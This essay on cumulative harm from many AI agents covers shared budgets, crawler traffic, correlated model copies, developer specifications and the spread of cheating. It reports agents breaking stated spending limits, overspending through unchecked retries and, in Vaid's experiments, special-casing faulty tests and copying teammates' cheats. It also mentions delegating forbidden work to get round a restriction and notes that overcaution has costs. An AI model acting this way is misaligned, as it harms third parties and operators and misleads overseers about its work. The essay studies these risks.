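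*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) comes closer, because nobody was trying to do harm. It tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were "sparse but severe", so the damage built up through occasional large mistakes rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% of the remaining content per interaction. Comparing the document before and after each edit might have caught many of them.

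The simplest repeated harm comes from doing something twice. In Lia and Dipta's test, agents sometimes received an error that didn't reveal whether an action, such as a payment, had gone through. An agent that tried again without checking could pay twice. Among the weaker models, this hazard alone caused failures in 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. The test shows how repetition can start, but not whether an agent would stop after many payments.

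Spending limits have had a little more attention. In a side experiment, *SEAM* replaced some of the safety facts with limits on cost or entitlement, such as a cap of £250 on any tour. When the limit appeared only on a page, a DeepSeek model broke it in every run without extended reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with it. When the user stated the limit, the model still broke it in 61.0% and 38.5% of runs, respectively. Checking these per-step limits only requires comparing two numbers. An agent that breaks them is unlikely to keep to a daily total that it has to calculate itself.

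*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that groups of language-model agents tended to use up a simulated supply of apples that human groups preserved. Several agents shared the supply, so the result can't show what a single agent would do if it controlled every withdrawal.

Another gap is that runs in *SEAM* were short, lasting at most 40 steps, with half taking no more than about 12. A direct test of repeated harm would give an agent the same innocent task hundreds or thousands of times, with a tipping point somewhere in the series, and record whether the agent ever stopped or asked for advice. The test would also need a harmless control version with no tipping point, to identify agents that stop for no reason. It should also vary whether the agent learns the safe total from its instructions, from a document or only from a gauge.

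Outside the laboratory, agents' repeated actions have already cost people money. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent. In a typical pattern, an agent keeps retrying a failed request. Each retry costs a few cents, but if nothing caps the total, the retries can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases came from 18 families of software, so the problem isn't limited to one company. However, Khan searched specifically for overruns and warns that the collection can't show how common they are.

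Khan also found 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that their project had no proper way to limit an agent's budget, and 14 requests from users for such a feature. Operators have good reason to ask, because an agent's overspending appears on their own bill. When the harm falls on others, as it did on the farm's neighbours, the operator may never receive a bill that reveals it.

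## Many copies and many agents acting at once

Suppose ten farms share the aquifer, and each runs an agent with the 499 mm budget that protected the wells when only one farm was pumping. If all ten agents use their full budgets, the water table falls 4,990 mm. The neighbours' wells fail long before that, when each agent has used only about a tenth of its budget and its record shows no violation.

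The owners gave each agent a cap that was suitable for the aquifer as a whole. Smaller caps per agent only postpone the problem, because with 5,000 agents on the same aquifer, a single draw each is enough to ruin the wells.

### What a shared budget needs

Agents that share a budget need a common count, so that every draw by any of them comes off the same 499 mm. Reading the water gauge before each draw isn't quite enough. If a thousand agents read the gauge at once when the water table has fallen 498.9 mm, each sees room for one more draw, they all pump, and the total fall reaches 598.9 mm. To prevent this, a central record has to handle requests one at a time and reserve the water before the pump starts.

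Agents that can't always reach a central record could instead have fixed shares of the budget, which would be 49.9 mm each for ten farms. Fixed shares need no communication, but if five farms leave their fields unplanted, half the budget goes unused. A compromise is to hand out the budget in blocks of 1 mm, each enough for ten draws, so that an idle agent holds very little unused budget.

The owners also need a rule for dividing the budget. First come, first served gives every agent a reason to pump early, before the water runs out. Equal shares remove that reason but don't account for the water being worth more to some farms than to others. Suppose there are two farms, and a draw is worth 3 units to one and 1 unit to the other. With 2,495 draws each, they earn 9,980 units between them. If the first farm buys the second one's share at 2 units a draw, it makes all 4,990 draws, they earn 14,970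 units between them, and both are better off. The drawback of a market is that water goes to whoever can pay most. If every agent gets a share, an owner can get more water by running more agents, so the shares should belong to owners or to plots of land.

The problem is hardest when the agents have different owners. If nine farms stop drawing water when the total reaches 499 mm, a tenth farm outside the scheme can still ruin the wells with ten more draws. The gauge at least shows the total without anyone's cooperation, but nothing similar tracks the private facts that agents from twenty companies have each disclosed about the same person.

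### Crawlers on public websites

Crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages in bulk, have already caused this kind of harm. Many of them collect text and images to train AI models. A single request puts almost no load on a website. But in April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for images, video and other media files had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to them. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which take more resources to deliver because they have to come from its main data centres.

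Open-source software projects have fewer resources to handle the load. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for many of them, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May, including nearly 10 in a single day. The bandwidth cost more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler download the same files repeatedly, so this traffic came from a single program, whereas Wikimedia's figures combine the traffic of many operators.

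Most crawlers are much simpler than language-model agents, so these figures don't show how often such agents would overload a website. They do show that the harm can fall on someone whose losses don't appear in any operator's accounts. A website can limit requests from each address, but this doesn't cap the total, and operators can spread their requests over thousands of addresses.

### Duties when nobody is in charge

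Elizabeth Kahn, a political theorist at Durham University, examines what individuals should do about harms like these in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023). She considers harm from many uncoordinated acts, where the outcome is worse than all the wrongful harm we can attribute to the acts individually. Some of these harms have thresholds, and in others each act makes an insignificant difference. In a third type, which she calls compound, different kinds of act do damage only in combination.

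Elizabeth Kahn argues that people's main duty is to "collectivize", which means working towards institutions that can prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. A government can assign different tasks to different people and spread the burden. More people will obey it than would follow an informal norm, partly because they can expect others to obey too. It can also choose one scheme when several would work, so that people don't follow different ones. For the farms, this would mean setting up the shared budget and appointing someone to enforce it.

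Institutions take time, and governments often fail to act, so she adds a duty of restraint for urgent cases. She builds on Nefsky's idea that people have reason to hold back while it is still undecided whether the harm will happen and their restraint could help prevent it. She rejects a ban on every kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm. Such a ban would stop any affluent person from renting a home in a working-class area, because gentrification happens when many affluent people rent there.

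She compares this with Parfit's earlier principle about the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Suppose 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is safe alone, but mixing any amount of all three produces a gas that kills six people. Parfit's principle requires only the 20 who release A to stop, while Nefsky's requires all 90 to stop. Elizabeth Kahn prefers the wider duty because the narrow one fails if a single person ignores it, and because it's unfair to put the whole burden on the people who happen to use A.

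The argument about reliability depends on how often people break each duty. Suppose they do so independently.

| Share of people who break the duty | Chance of gas if only A's users must stop | Chance of gas if everyone must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 64% | 44% |

If people disobey both duties at the same rate, the wider duty is safer. But it requires 70 more people to give something up, and they may resent it. If 1% would break the narrow duty and 5% would break the wider one, the chance of gas rises from 18% with the narrow duty to 44% with the wider one. If anything, this objection strengthens her case for institutions, since neither duty is dependable without enforcement.

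### When the agents are copies

The figures in the table would be very different if the 90 people were copies of one AI model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, so they tend to make similar choices in similar situations, although they may have different information and their output is usually somewhat random. If copies always chose alike and broke a duty 5% of the time, the chance of gas would be 5% under either duty. Disasters would be rarer, but in each one every copy would fail at once, and extending the duty to more copies wouldn't help.

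Correlation also undermines the excuse that a single agent's act makes no difference. Suppose 10,000 farms each use a copy of the same model, and each copy must decide whether to make one draw, worth 1 unit to its farm. If one copy relied on that excuse, all the others would too. The farms would gain 10,000 units and the neighbours would lose 20,000.

It's debatable whether a copy should consider choices that resemble its own but that it doesn't cause. The developer can ignore this debate, because changing the model changes what every copy does. Choosing how the model treats one draw therefore sets a policy for all draws.

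### Acting as if every copy will do the same

One simple rule is for each copy to act as if every other copy will do the same. For the 10,000 farms, this means comparing 10,000 draws with none, so every copy leaves its pump off and the wells survive. But the farms also lose thousands of draws that would have been harmless. The copies could do much better with a randomized policy.

| Chance that each copy draws | Average number of draws | Chance that the wells fail | Average balance |
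|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48% | 4,800 | About 1 in 30,000 | +4,799 |
| 50% | 5,000 | About 1 in 2 | About −5,100 |
| 100% | 10,000 | Certain | −10,000 |

If each copy draws with a 48% probability, the copies get nearly all the benefit without exchanging any messages. But the policy depends on an accurate count of the copies. If there are really 11,000, about 5,280 will draw and the wells will almost certainly fail. Each copy must also make its own random choice. If they all used the same random number, they would all draw or all hold back.

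Taken literally, the rule would forbid much harmless activity. Elizabeth Kahn points out that someone may walk through a fragile wilderness if they reliably know that few others will, even though thousands of walkers would destroy it. A travel assistant that assumed every copy would send its user there could never recommend the place. An agent in a house with a gas leak should phone the emergency line even though a million simultaneous calls would jam it, because hardly any of the other copies have a leak to report.

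The rule can also permit too much. Suppose the wells fail at 5,000 draws, and 3,000 copies share the aquifer with 3,000 farmers who are certain to make one draw each. The copies alone would do no harm, so the rule lets them all pump, and the wells fail.

A better rule counts only the copies likely to face the same choice and adds what everyone else will do. Let n be the number of those copies, q the chance that each one draws, g the gain from a draw, m the number of draws by others and H the total harm. The copies should use the q that makes

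n × q × g − the average of H(m + the copies' draws)

as large as possible. This avoids the mistakes about the wilderness and the 3,000 farmers, but a single copy seldom knows n or m. The company that runs the copies may be able to count them, and could tell each one the total or enforce a shared budget for all of them.

### What the developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, lists scale and correlation among the differences between Claude and a human professional. Claude deals with enormous numbers of people, and because copies of a model share the same weights, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

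They therefore suggest that Claude treat each reply as a policy. Claude usually can't check who is asking, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that it should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage.

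This resembles the better rule above, since it concerns the people likely to send a particular message and not every user of Claude. But these examples involve a mix of good and bad users, and the harm from one answer doesn't depend on the others. With the travel assistant, all the users may be harmless, and the damage depends on how many of them take the advice. A model would have to extend the exercise to cover the combined effect of the replies.

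Askell and colleagues also insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. This matters when the rule is taken literally, because copies repeat an overcautious choice as widely as a reckless one.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, listed controlling the side effects of agents' actions among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the section on controlling and communicating side effects had moved from "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to "user" level, which a user can explicitly override.

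The change may make little practical difference, because users could already authorise many side effects. But the user at the farm is the owner, who profits from the pumping while the neighbours bear the harm. The neighbours would then have to rely on the rules about harm to others.

Mowshowitz also found two additions that are relevant to groups of agents. The first, a root-level rule, tells the model to treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. Without this rule, thousands of copies might all mistake the same real task for a test. The second says the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work, so an agent with a budget of 499 mm shouldn't start a second agent to continue pumping. Neither addition gives separately owned agents a shared count.

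### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also become more alike after deployment by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They could accept the failure or report the test, but their instructions forbade writing code that special-cased the test to pass it.

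Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was added to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated. So part of what looked like group behaviour was many copies responding the same way to the same sentence.

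The record itself then strongly influenced whether agents cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the reviewed cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the previous code of six others, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30%, or about 57 agents per network, three rounds later. In a separate experiment with teams of 256 and an empty record, 2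 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, two or three of the 191 would have cheated. Agents that could see at least one example of cheating cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Copying explains only part of this rise, because 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test and no examples of cheating. When the honest agents posted warnings about the test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

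The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, and none removed it. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in the rules for accepting work rather than in the code that agents can see. But another Claude model hadn't copied cheats under Vaid's acceptance rules either, so the choice of model may explain Mawer's result just as well.

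Some evidence of spread comes from outside planned experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. The foundation cautions that it is unclear how strong the effect is, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid's experiments matter here because a designer might test one agent, find that it breaks a rule 1% of the time, and expect 10 violations among 1,000 agents. The designer would be assuming that one agent's violation doesn't make another's more likely. If agents can read one another's work, the designer needs to test them together. The experiments all involved programming, though, and cheating on a test isn't cumulative harm in itself.

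### Many lesser harms across a society

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis of accumulative catastrophe is that lesser harms from AI as a whole could weaken institutions, markets and public trust so much that a modest shock sets off a chain of failures from which civilisation might never recover. These harms include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance, discrimination and the loss of jobs to automation. People usually treat each of them as a social problem, not a threat to civilisation. In Elizabeth Kahn's terms, the catastrophe would be a compound harm.

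The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and explicitly excludes a combination of events that is "bad in sum". This is only a definition, and a civilisation that collapsed after many small harms would be no better off than one that collapsed after a single event.

A more serious objection is that the hypothesis is hard to test. It depends on critical thresholds, and Kasirzadeh leaves their values for later work, suggesting that researchers could estimate them from past trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. Until someone does, ten years of minor disruptions without a collapse would fit the hypothesis and its denial equally well, because the threshold might still lie ahead. Societies also repair themselves. Newspapers correct false stories, courts restrict surveillance and workers find other jobs. Damage builds up only if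 new harms arrive faster than people recover from old ones, and the rate of recovery could differ greatly between, say, trust in elections and the security of a power grid.
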